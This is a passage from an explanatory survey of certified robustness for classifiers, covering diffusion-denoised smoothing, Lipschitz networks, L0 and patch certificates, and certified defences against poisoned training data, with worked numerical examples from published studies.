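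Image generators run the model hundreds of times, removing a little noise at each step. Carlini and colleagues ran it once and took its first estimate of the clean image. This estimate is blurry but mostly faithful. The usual process adds fresh noise at every step, which destroys information about the original, and it fills the gaps with invented detail that can turn the picture into something else. (A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the model 35 times for each copy.)

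A diffusion model also learns from many noise levels, which seems to explain much of its advantage over earlier denoisers. When Carlini and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 with only σ = 0.5 noise, a standard classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the denoised images at that noise level. When they trained on the full range of noise levels, the classifier labelled 72.3% correctly.

For ImageNet, they combined two public models without training either one. The first is a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, and the second is BEiT, a classifier with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy on its own. The table compares their certified accuracy on 1,000 test images with earlier results.

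| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best noise-trained result by 2022 | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble of noise-trained networks beats their method at a radius of 1.5, although they describe the method as ahead up to a radius of 2. They suspect that when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original image, and that this sometimes produces an image of the wrong class.

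The number of samples may also matter at a radius of 3. With σ = 1, the winning label's proven share of the vote must be at least 99.87%. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image, so at most 3 could receive a different label. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 could.

Some of the improvement comes from extra data, because BEiT was trained on more images than the standard ImageNet training set contains. A CIFAR-10 experiment gives a rough idea of how much the extra data matters. At a radius of 0.5, a classifier pretrained on other images had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 55.7% for one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, so a little extra training made up for the missing data.

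### Correcting the denoiser's errors

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, looked at what the classifier receives. A diffusion model usually estimates the noise and subtracts it. If its estimate is n̂, the denoised image is

x + σ(n − n̂)

so the error in the estimate is multiplied by σ. The heavier the noise, the less the result looks like the images that the classifier was trained on.

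They dealt with this by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images made harder to classify. For each training image, they drew random noise, adjusted it by one gradient step to increase the classifier's error on the denoised image, and trained the classifier on the resulting denoised image. With a smaller version of BEiT and no fine-tuning, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62% at a radius of 0.5, 54% at 1 and 13% at 3. Fine-tuning on denoised images with unadjusted noise raised these figures to 68%, 59% and 22%, and fine-tuning with the adjusted noise raised them to 74%, 64% and 29%.

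These figures come from only 100 test images, so 64% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 74% is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The improvement at a radius of 3 is more convincing, because certified accuracy more than doubled with the same denoiser and the same 10,000 noisy copies. This also suggests that the small number of copies was not the main reason certified accuracy had been low at that radius.

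Another solution is to do without the separate classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model that takes a label as an additional input. They added further noise to each noisy copy, used the model to reconstruct the image under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, with no extra data, the smoothed version of this classifier certified 70.7% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%.

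The drawback is that the classifier must compute separate reconstructions for every label, and ImageNet has a thousand. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation on ImageNet about a thousandfold by using the same noise for all labels and discarding unlikely labels early. They also proved a Lipschitz constant for a diffusion classifier without the smoothing vote, but this certified an average radius of only 0.156.

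### Smoothing and Lipschitz networks at the same radius

A Lipschitz network such as LipNeXt gives a deterministic certificate from a single forward pass. The table compares it with smoothing on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Extra data | Passes per certificate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 22.4% | 41.0% | None | 1 | Deterministic |
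| Cohen and colleagues | 37% | 57% | None | 100,100 | Probabilistic |
| Carlini and colleagues | 54.3% | 77.1% | Yes, for the classifier | About 10,000 | Probabilistic |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 79% | Pretrained classifier | About 10,000 | Probabilistic |

The comparison is uneven. The two diffusion-based methods benefit from pretrained classifiers, and each of their passes runs two large networks. The smoothing results come from 100 to 1,000 test images, because certifying more would take too long. LipNeXt was trained for this radius, while the classifier from Carlini and colleagues was not trained on noisy images.

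Data and network size don't explain the whole gap. Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters and no extra data, certified 15 percentage points more than a LipNeXt network with 80 times as many parameters. Other noise-trained classifiers without extra data reached 44.6%. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network certified 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, using generated images. Chen and colleagues certified 70.7% at the larger radius of 0.5 without generated images.

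The rest of the gap may come from the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks, since smoothing puts no such restriction on its base classifier.

Hu and colleagues, who designed LipNeXt, argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security depends on the guarantee, and that reducing this chance would take many more noisy copies of the input. The second claim is somewhat overstated. When the vote is unanimous, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many copies for the same radius. In the earlier example with 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the stricter limit lowers the certified radius from about 1.15 to about 1.14 with no extra copies. The chance of a false certificate can therefore be made very small, though never zero.

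### Cheaper certificates for one given input

The number of passes is harder to reduce. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used can process 825 noisy images per second on one A100 graphics card. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes, so certifying all 10,000 test images takes two weeks.

If the first few thousand votes already give a good enough radius, further votes add little. Voracek's 2024 method uses confidence bounds that remain valid when sampling stops early. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues tested it on ImageNet in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). It took 24.9 seconds per image, compared with 123.5 for standard smoothing, with almost the same certified accuracy. Its failure probability still comes only from the sampling for the input being certified.

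Lin and colleagues' method runs the network once on the clean image, instead of on noisy copies, and calculates how quickly its internal features change with the input. It treats the features as changing linearly, so Gaussian noise in the input becomes Gaussian noise in the scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from it takes little time because it doesn't require running the network. The method counts how often the predicted label has the highest probability and puts a lower bound on that share into the usual radius formula.

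This took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. It cut the time for a CIFAR-10 certificate on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

The stated failure probability again covers only the random sampling for one input. The samples come from an approximation to the smoothed classifier, and the failure probability doesn't cover the approximation's errors. Suppose the input is a single number x and the network predicts "plus" when 1 − 100x² is positive. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the linear approximation labels every noisy copy "plus". With σ = 0.5, only 16% of the noisy copies fall close enough to 0 for the network to label them "plus". The smoothed classifier therefore returns "minus", and a certificate for "plus" would be false.

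The results on ImageNet suggest that this is a serious problem. For networks trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 67.0% at radius 0, whereas standard sampling gave 0.4%, which means that the correct label hardly ever won a majority of the real votes. The two figures cannot both be right for the same smoothed classifier. Lin and colleagues do prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the scores vary little. However, their bound contains an unspecified constant, omits the error of the linear step, and is not used to calculate the radius. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image has a typical L2 length of about 194, and a linear approximation may not be accurate over that distance. Until someone bounds these errors, the method estimates the radius but does not certify it.

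### Certificates that hold on average

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the base classifier and record each label's share of the votes. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image alone, and measure how wrong this approximation is.

The surrogate sometimes predicts too high a share, so Park and colleagues compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of calibration images. They choose a margin δ large enough to cover the overestimate on most of these images and subtract it from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts a share of q for its top label, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). For example, with q = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32.

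On four image datasets, the share of images that RRISE classified correctly and certified at some positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing's. Preparing the surrogate takes so much computation that RRISE saves time only after about 50,000 to 100,000 certificates. Park and colleagues did not test it on the full ImageNet.

Both methods used a failure probability of 25% in this comparison, but it meant different things. For standard smoothing, each input had at most a 25% chance of getting a false bound, depending on the noise drawn for that input. For RRISE, the 25% is an average over inputs like those in the calibration set. RRISE draws no noise at run time, so its bound for a particular image is either right every time or wrong every time.

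Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also accept an average guarantee, but theirs covers attacked inputs. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the received image once, runs the classifier, and approves the prediction if its confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run full smoothing certificates on a few hundred clean images. A false approval is possible only for images that smoothing fails to certify, so they choose a threshold at which the proxy rarely approves such images.

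An attacker can make such approvals more common by moving the image, and the smoothing theorem limits by how much. To keep false approvals below 5% under attacks of length r, their rate on clean images has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5, this rate is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5, and less than 0.1% at 0.75. Showing that a rate is as low as the last one takes about 1,200 calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500 in their main tests, so the basic method could certify nothing at a radius of 0.75.

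With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the proxy had a certified accuracy of 48.5% at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing with 2,000 passes. The proxy needed 51 passes, 50 of them for the vote that chose the label. The gap was much wider at a radius of 0.5, where the proxy had 28.0% and smoothing had 47.6%. Another version recovers the lost certificates by running the full smoothing certificate whenever the proxy fails to certify an input, but it still takes an average of 829 passes per image at a radius of 0.14.

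### Why an average is a weaker promise under attack

Suppose a certificate always fails on 5% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its average failure rate is 5%, but a user whose input came from an attacker may face a much higher rate, because the attacker can look for inputs in that 5%. Standard smoothing doesn't have this weakness because its 0.1% limit on the failure rate applies to each input separately. The limit holds even for an input chosen by an attacker, since the defender draws the noise after the input arrives.

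RRISE is more exposed to attack than the other average guarantee. Its calibration assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which isn't true of images an attacker has altered. The surrogate is also an ordinary network that takes the received image without added noise, so an attacker could search for a small change that makes it assign high confidence to the wrong label. Even when the certificate for a clean image is correct, it guarantees only that the smoothed classifier would give the same answer on altered versions, while the user gets the surrogate's answer, which may change.

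The proxy certificate holds when an attacker alters a typical image within the stated radius. It doesn't protect against an attacker who also chooses the starting image, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the risk can exceed 5% for rare classes. The 5% limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of the images, so the guarantee alone would allow about one in six approvals to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was much lower, at 0.26% of all images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where occasional errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

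## How can a classifier be certified when an attacker changes a few pixels completely?

An L0 attacker can set a few entries of the input to any permitted values. Gaussian smoothing gives some protection against such an attacker. If every entry lies between 0 and 1, changing ρ entries moves the input by at most √ρ, so an L2 radius above √ρ covers every attack on ρ entries. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, which therefore also holds against a change to any one colour value of one pixel. Covering changes to four colour values requires a radius of 2, at which their certified accuracy was 19%. This conversion is wasteful because an L2 certificate also covers small changes to all 150,528 values at once, which an L0 attacker can't make.

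Bound propagation has a different problem, because it needs a convex set of permitted inputs. If one copy of an image has only its first pixel changed and another has only its second pixel changed, their average has both pixels changed, so the set of images with a single changed pixel is not convex. The smallest box containing these images is the set of all possible images, and no useful classifier gives the same answer on every image.

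### Replacing entries at random

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) still uses smoothing, but with noise suited to counting changed pixels. In each noisy copy, every entry keeps its value with probability α and changes to each of the K other permitted values with probability β = (1 − α)/K.

Suppose that α is 0.1 and each entry has 256 possible values, so β is about 0.0035. The attacker changes one entry from a to b. The attack affects the noisy copies only through the value they have at that entry:

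| Value in the noisy copy | Share before the attack | Share after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 0.35% |
| b | 0.35% | 10% |
| Any other | 89.65% | 89.65% |

The worst base classifier gives label A to every copy in the first row, because the attack makes those copies rarer, and to just enough copies in the third row to make up the rest of A's share. The attack then lowers A's share of the vote by about 9.65 percentage points, so A keeps its majority if it started with more than about 59.65%. This is the same Neyman–Pearson argument as for Gaussian noise, applied to a few groups of outcomes instead of a continuous density.

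Changing more entries creates more groups. If a noisy copy differs from the original input in u entries and from the attacked input in v, the original is (α/β)^(v−u) times as likely as the attacked input to produce it. Lee and colleagues counted the copies in every group and assigned them to label A in order of this ratio, highest first. They used exact large integers because the probabilities were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. On ImageNet, the computation took about four days for each combination of α and number of changed entries, but the resulting threshold works for any model and any image of that size.

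Lee and colleagues certified 53.8% of ImageNet images against one changed colour value and 17.6% against seven, compared with 37.2% and 13.8% for Gaussian smoothing. A more direct comparison uses MNIST images reduced to black and white. Adding Gaussian noise to such an image and rounding each pixel back to black or white is the same as flipping pixels at random, so both proofs apply to the same smoothed classifier. Lee and colleagues' proof certified images against an average of 3.5 changed pixels, compared with 1.8 for the Gaussian proof.

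The new bound was still loose beyond one pixel. Lee and colleagues tried every possible change to one or two pixels of these images and found true robust accuracies of 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two, while their certificates covered 92.1% and 77.4%. As with Gaussian smoothing, a tighter certificate needs some knowledge of the base classifier. They could compute the worst case exactly for decision trees that test each entry at most once.

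### Hiding pixels instead

A classifier can't distinguish the real values in a randomly corrupted image from the false ones, which make up nine out of ten entries in the example above. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation removes this problem by keeping k randomly chosen pixels and replacing all the others with a special symbol that means "no information". The smoothed classifier takes its vote over the possible choices of k pixels.

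The symbol for a hidden pixel must differ from every real colour. For a greyscale pixel with value s, Levine and Feizi gave the network two numbers, s and 1 − s, and used two zeros for a hidden pixel. Black is then (0, 1), white is (1, 0), and no shade of grey produces (0, 0). Filling the hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images worked almost as well, probably because few real pixels have exactly that value, so the network could still distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones.

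The certificate comes from counting. Suppose that the attacker changes ρ of the d pixels. If the k visible pixels include none of the changed ones, the original and attacked images look identical after ablation, and the base classifier gives the same answer for both. A vote can change only if at least one changed pixel is visible. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid all the changed pixels, so the share of votes at risk is

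Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k)

For example, if two pixels of a five-pixel image are visible, there are ten possible pairs. If the attacker changes one pixel, four of those pairs include it, so Δ is 0.4.

If the leading label has a share pA of the votes, it still has at least pA − Δ after the attack. It keeps its majority, and the prediction holds, if

pA > 1/2 + Δ

The values that the attacker writes into the changed pixels appear nowhere in this condition.

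MNIST images have 784 pixels, and Levine and Feizi got their best results with 45 visible. For an attack on eight pixels, all eight must be among the 739 hidden ones for a vote to be safe. The chance of this is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.62

so Δ is about 0.38, and the leading label needs more than 88% of the votes. Levine and Feizi estimated a lower bound on this share from 10,000 random ablations, with a failure probability of 5%.

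### How many pixels ablation can cover

No label can have more than 100% of the votes, so ablation can't certify anything once Δ reaches one half. With 45 visible pixels on MNIST, this happens at 12 changed pixels, so no image can be certified against more than 11. Hiding more pixels raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

The table shows this trade-off. The median certificate is the number of changed pixels against which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label. The last column follows from the formula for Δ.

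| Dataset | Visible pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 17 |

On ImageNet, with 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible, the median certificate for correctly classified images was 33 pixels, out of a possible 34. Certifying 33 pixels requires more than 98% of the votes. Better recognition of ablated images would therefore mainly help by certifying more images, or by making it possible to hide more pixels.

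Ablation lowers clean accuracy considerably on colour photographs. Without it, similar networks reach 76% on ImageNet and 93% on CIFAR-10. Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from overfitting. With 75 visible pixels, the base classifier labelled 99% of ablated training images correctly but only 74% of ablated test images, even though training hardly ever repeated the same ablation.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier with a method that needs only its predictions, counting an abstention as a success. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The true median distance to the nearest successful attack therefore lies between 8 and 31 pixels. The proof can't certify more than 11 pixels for this classifier, so this limit may account for much of the gap.

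### Why hiding beats corrupting

Levine and Feizi's random ablation had a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST, compared with 4 for Lee and colleagues' random replacement, and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 1. The ImageNet gap is wider than these figures suggest because Lee and colleagues counted each colour value separately. Their median image was certified against a change to one colour value of one pixel, whereas ablation certified the median image against changes to all three colour values of 16 pixels. The medians for ablation did not change when Levine and Feizi repeated their certification with the same number of samples and failure probability as Lee and colleagues.

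Ablation does better than random replacement because it gives the base classifier an easier task, not because its proof requires a smaller share of the votes. For a single change, random replacement with α = 0.1 requires about 59.65% of the votes. Ablation requires the same share if it keeps 9.65% of the entries, slightly fewer than random replacement leaves unaltered on average.

Levine and Feizi compared ablation with random replacement by calculating how much information one noisy copy carries about the original image. They counted colour values separately. Ablation keeps 14,521 values of 8 bits each, or 116,168 bits. A copy with random replacements carries only about 50,590 bits, because nothing marks which values are original. These figures only illustrate the effect, since they assume for simplicity that all images are equally likely, which is far from true of real images.

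### A proof that the bound cannot improve

Levine and Feizi also gave a version of their certificate that estimates the runner-up's share pB separately. In the worst case the attack moves Δ from the leader to the runner-up, so the leader is safe if pA − pB > 2Δ. Jia, Wang and colleagues tightened this condition in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and proved that their version cannot be improved without more information about the base classifier.

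The proof sorts the ablated images into those that only the original image can produce, those that only the attacked image can produce, and those that both can produce. In the worst case, the leading class gets every vote in the first group and the runner-up gets every vote in the second. A base classifier could behave this way, so any larger certificate would sometimes be false.

The tightening relies on the number of possible ablations being finite. With ten possible pairs of visible pixels, every label's true share is a multiple of 0.1, so a lower bound of 0.83 rounds up to 0.9, and an upper bound on the runner-up's share rounds down to a multiple of 0.1. But for 45 visible pixels on MNIST there are about 4 × 10⁷³ possible ablations, so the rounding makes no practical difference.

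The more useful result is for services that return several labels. To push the correct label out of the top three, an attacker must lift three rivals above it, and those rivals must share the votes that change. Suppose the correct label has 50% of the votes, its three strongest rivals have 20%, 10% and 10%, and 45 of the 784 pixels are visible. Jia and colleagues' formula then guarantees that the label stays first after any change to two pixels and stays in the top three after any change to five. On ImageNet, they certified that the correct label stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker changed five pixels, compared with only 9.0% when they converted an L2 certificate for the top three labels.

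### A classifier made of boxes

Randomized ablation needs thousands of runs of the network, and its certificates are probabilistic. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) avoided both problems in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* by using a classifier called Box-NN, for which the L0 calculation is easy.

Box-NN stores labeled boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box's limits, since those are the pixels that would have to change to bring the image inside the box. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box.

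Changing one pixel changes the image's distance to any box by at most 1. Each change can therefore move the image at most one step further from the nearest box and one step closer to a box with a different label, which reduces the gap between the two distances by at most 2. If the nearest box is 10 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 37 away, the gap is 27. Closing it takes at least 14 changes, so changing 13 or fewer pixels cannot alter the prediction. This certificate is deterministic, and computing it takes only comparisons and counting.

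Training is harder because the distance changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no useful gradient. Pal and colleagues started with small boxes around randomly chosen training images and replaced the count with a smooth penalty for falling outside the limits. On MNIST, Box-NN reached a median certificate of 13 pixels. Pal and colleagues list 8 for Levine and Feizi's method, 10 for Jia and colleagues' version, and 9 and 12 for two versions of feature partition aggregation, which takes a vote over fixed groups of pixels. Rounding is far too small to explain the difference between 8 and 10, but a separate estimate of the runner-up's share may explain part of it. On Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN reached 22 pixels, compared with 16 for ablation.

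Box-NN also loses some accuracy, which these medians don't show. Some versions of the earlier methods certified more images than Box-NN against small attacks, and Box-NN overtook them only as the number of changed pixels grew. Pal and colleagues also found boxes difficult to train on more complicated datasets and reported no results beyond MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

A theorem motivated the design of Box-NN: if some classifier is robust to changes in ε of n pixels, then at least one class must have most of its images in a small part of the input space. The volume of that part is at most a constant times exp(−ε²/n), where the whole space has volume 1. For 13 pixels out of 784, the exponential is about 0.81 and the constant is greater than 1, so the bound is very weak for MNIST at this attack size, and the evidence for Box-NN is its measured performance.

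### Checking every set of pixels in an ordinary network

Smoothing and Box-NN certify classifiers designed to be certified. For an ordinary network, a verifier could in principle prove, for each set of t pixels, that no values of those pixels change the prediction. Once the set is fixed, the permitted inputs form a box, which standard verifiers can handle. But an MNIST image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels and 320 trillion sets of six.

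CoVerD, a verifier by Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, needs far fewer proofs because each one covers many sets. If the prediction holds when 34 particular pixels can all take any value, it also holds for every group of four among those 34. The task is then to find a collection of larger sets such that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. With seven pixels and t = 2, for example, there are 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain them all:

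{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 7}

CoVerD uses GPUPoly, a fast verifier based on linear relaxations, to try to prove that the classifier is robust to any changes within each set of pixels. When a proof fails, CoVerD splits the set into smaller overlapping ones that still cover every group of t pixels in it, and tries again. If a set has shrunk to t pixels and GPUPoly still fails, an exact solver decides the case, so the method is sound and complete.

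Larger sets mean fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. For one MNIST image and t = 4, CoVerD could choose between 292,561 sets averaging 34 pixels and 137,561 sets averaging 41. In trial runs, GPUPoly succeeded on 94% of sets of 34 pixels and only 66% of sets of 41, so CoVerD chose the smaller sets. It proved the image robust in about 23 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards, with 659,326 calls to GPUPoly and none to the exact solver.

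Shapira and colleagues' verifier, CoVerD, proved images robust to changes in any four pixels 2.8 times as fast on average as the previous verifier, Calzone. For five pixels, it was 5.1 times as fast. On harder tasks, with five or six pixels changed, CoVerD settled 73% within five hours each. It proved some images robust to changes in any six pixels within 42 minutes.

### Adding up the t most harmful changes

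GPUPoly assumes that all the pixels in a set can change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) removed this source of error in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. They described the convex hull of the L0 changes, the smallest convex set that contains them all, and showed how to compute exact bounds for a linear score over it.

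An attacker who may change t entries of the input can lower a linear score by at most the sum of the t largest reductions possible from changing single entries. For example, the score 2a − 3b + 7c is 3.95 at the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65). If every entry must stay between −1 and 1, moving a to −1 lowers the score by 1.4, moving b to 1 lowers it by 3, and moving c to −1 lowers it by 11.55. An attacker who may change two entries picks b and c, so the lowest possible score is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. Letting all three entries change gives −12, which is too pessimistic for this attacker.

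This rule gives the exact minimum over the L0 changes, even though they do not form a convex set, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The hull is the intersection of the input box and a second shape, which is similar to a set of changes with a limited sum of absolute values. Using the second shape alone can give too low a minimum, even though it has almost the same volume as the hull in high dimensions. Its long, thin corners extend outside the input box, where an attacker could use both changes on the same entry. In the example, c could then lower the score twice, giving 3.95 − 23.1 = −19.15.

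Certifying a network also requires linear bounds on its ReLUs, and these lose too much precision if the attacker can choose pixels from anywhere in the image. For single-pixel attacks, the new bounds alone certified 94 of the 97 robust images on a fully connected MNIST network, but none of the 94 robust images on the largest convolutional MNIST network and none of the 61 on a CIFAR-10 network.

The bounds are more useful inside CoVerD, where each proof involves at most 200 pixels. They let GPUPoly prove robustness for larger sets of pixels, so CoVerD needs fewer sets. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, this made verifying robust images 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The speedup was smallest on the largest MNIST network.

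The table shows what is feasible with the new bounds on eight A100 cards. For each network, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used ten images, skipped any that the network misclassified, and set a limit of five hours per image.

| Dataset | Network | Largest t tested | Minutes per robust image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, layers of 200 units | 4 | 3 to 74 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 5 | 1 to 148 |
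| MNIST | Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 6 | 3 to 201 |
| MNIST | Medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 5 | 2 to 64 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 3 | 11 to 218 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 5 | 3 to 37, one unsettled |
| Fashion-MNIST | Medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 4 | 2 to 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 3 | 25 to 158 |

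Complete verification against scattered changes is practical for three to six pixels on small networks. Ablation covers more pixels and works with ImageNet classifiers, but it certifies the smoothed classifier instead of the original network.

### Patches are easier than scattered pixels

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but they are all adjacent. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used this restriction to get much stronger certificates. They kept a single square block or vertical band of the image visible instead of scattered pixels.

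Suppose an attacker can cover a 3-by-3 patch anywhere in an 8-by-8 image, and the classifier sees only four pixels. If those four are chosen individually at random, the chance that at least one lies in the patch is 46%. If they form a randomly placed 2-by-2 block (which wraps around at the edges of the image), only 16 of its 64 possible positions overlap the patch, so the chance is 25%. Pixels in a block tend to hit or miss the patch together, so the attacker can affect fewer votes.

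A 5-by-5 patch covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image. To certify against changes to 25 pixels anywhere in the image, ablation could keep at most 27 pixels visible, because Δ would otherwise reach one half. When the changes are confined to the patch, ablation can instead keep a band four pixels wide, which contains 128 pixels. Only 8 of the band's 32 possible positions overlap the patch. The classifier can evaluate all 32 positions, so the vote is exact and the certificate is deterministic.

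Bands gave the best results. Against 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%. An earlier defence based on interval bounds had reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%, although it did better on MNIST. Against scattered changes on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the images only up to seven changed pixels. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of images against a 42-by-42 patch, which contains 1,764 pixels.

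### Changed tokens in language models

L0 distance also suits text, where an attacker can replace whole tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives certificates for detecting harmful requests after a limited number of token changes. It covers both random replacement, as in Lee and colleagues' method, and masking, the text version of ablation. The certificate uses a 99% lower bound on how often the detector still flags a request as harmful, estimated from a million noisy copies of each request. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the certified numbers of changes came fairly close to the upper limit, beyond which the changes would alter the request's meaning. Masking makes text hard to read, so some researchers have a language model fill in the gaps before classification. *CluCERT* (2025)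 instead filters the noisy text by clustering and calculates the certified radius on the filtered input, aiming for larger certificates with less computation.

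## How does the same idea certify against poisoned training data?

A classifier's prediction depends on both its training data and its input, so it can be written as g(T, x), where T is the training set and x is the test input. A certificate against evasion holds T fixed and bounds how far x must move before the prediction changes. The same idea applies to poisoning if we instead hold x fixed and bound how much of T must change, usually counted in training samples.

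A training set can be treated as one very large input whose entries are whole samples, so an attacker who completely corrupts a few samples is making an L0 change. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that such an attack can be easy, since an attacker may only need to create a user account if the system learns from its users' data.

The smoothing proofs apply to poisoned training data almost unchanged, because they hold for any function of the input, and "train a model on T, then classify the test input x" is a function of the training set T. The difficulty is computation, because each vote requires training a model instead of running one.

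### Average accuracy and single predictions

Steinhardt and colleagues gave a guarantee about average accuracy. Their defender discards training points that look like outliers and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker can add any points the filter lets through. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated how high such points could push the lowest training loss the defender can achieve. Since losses are never negative, this value also limits the classifier's loss on the clean training data, which should be close to its loss on new data.

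The guarantee assumes that training and test losses are close and that the filter removes few important clean points. With poisoned data equal to 30% of the clean training set, the guarantee limited test error to 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and to 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues found raised the error to no more than 4%. But their filter used the true centre of each class, which no real defender knows. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, an attack raised the error on 1s and 7s to 40%.

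A limit on average error doesn't protect any particular prediction. An attacker who wants one spam email to get through, or one loan application to fail, may succeed while barely changing the average. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed a pointwise guarantee, which gives each test input its own certificate. No earlier pointwise guarantee existed for any type of poisoning, and this one needs no assumption about where the data come from.

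As with evasion, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The true accuracy may be higher, because the certificates are computed as if the attacker could poison the training set differently for each test input.

### Flipping training labels at random

Rosenfeld and colleagues considered an attacker who can change training labels but not the images. They took the random replacement that Lee and colleagues had used on pixels and applied it to the labels. With two classes, the smoothed classifier flips each training label with probability q, trains a model, and returns the prediction that is most frequent over all such random flips. If that prediction has probability p, it survives any r label changes with

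r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

Estimating p by sampling would give very small certificates. If 100,000 trained models all agreed, the lower bound on p would be 0.99993, and with q = 0.1 the formula would certify only 2 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels,

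α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

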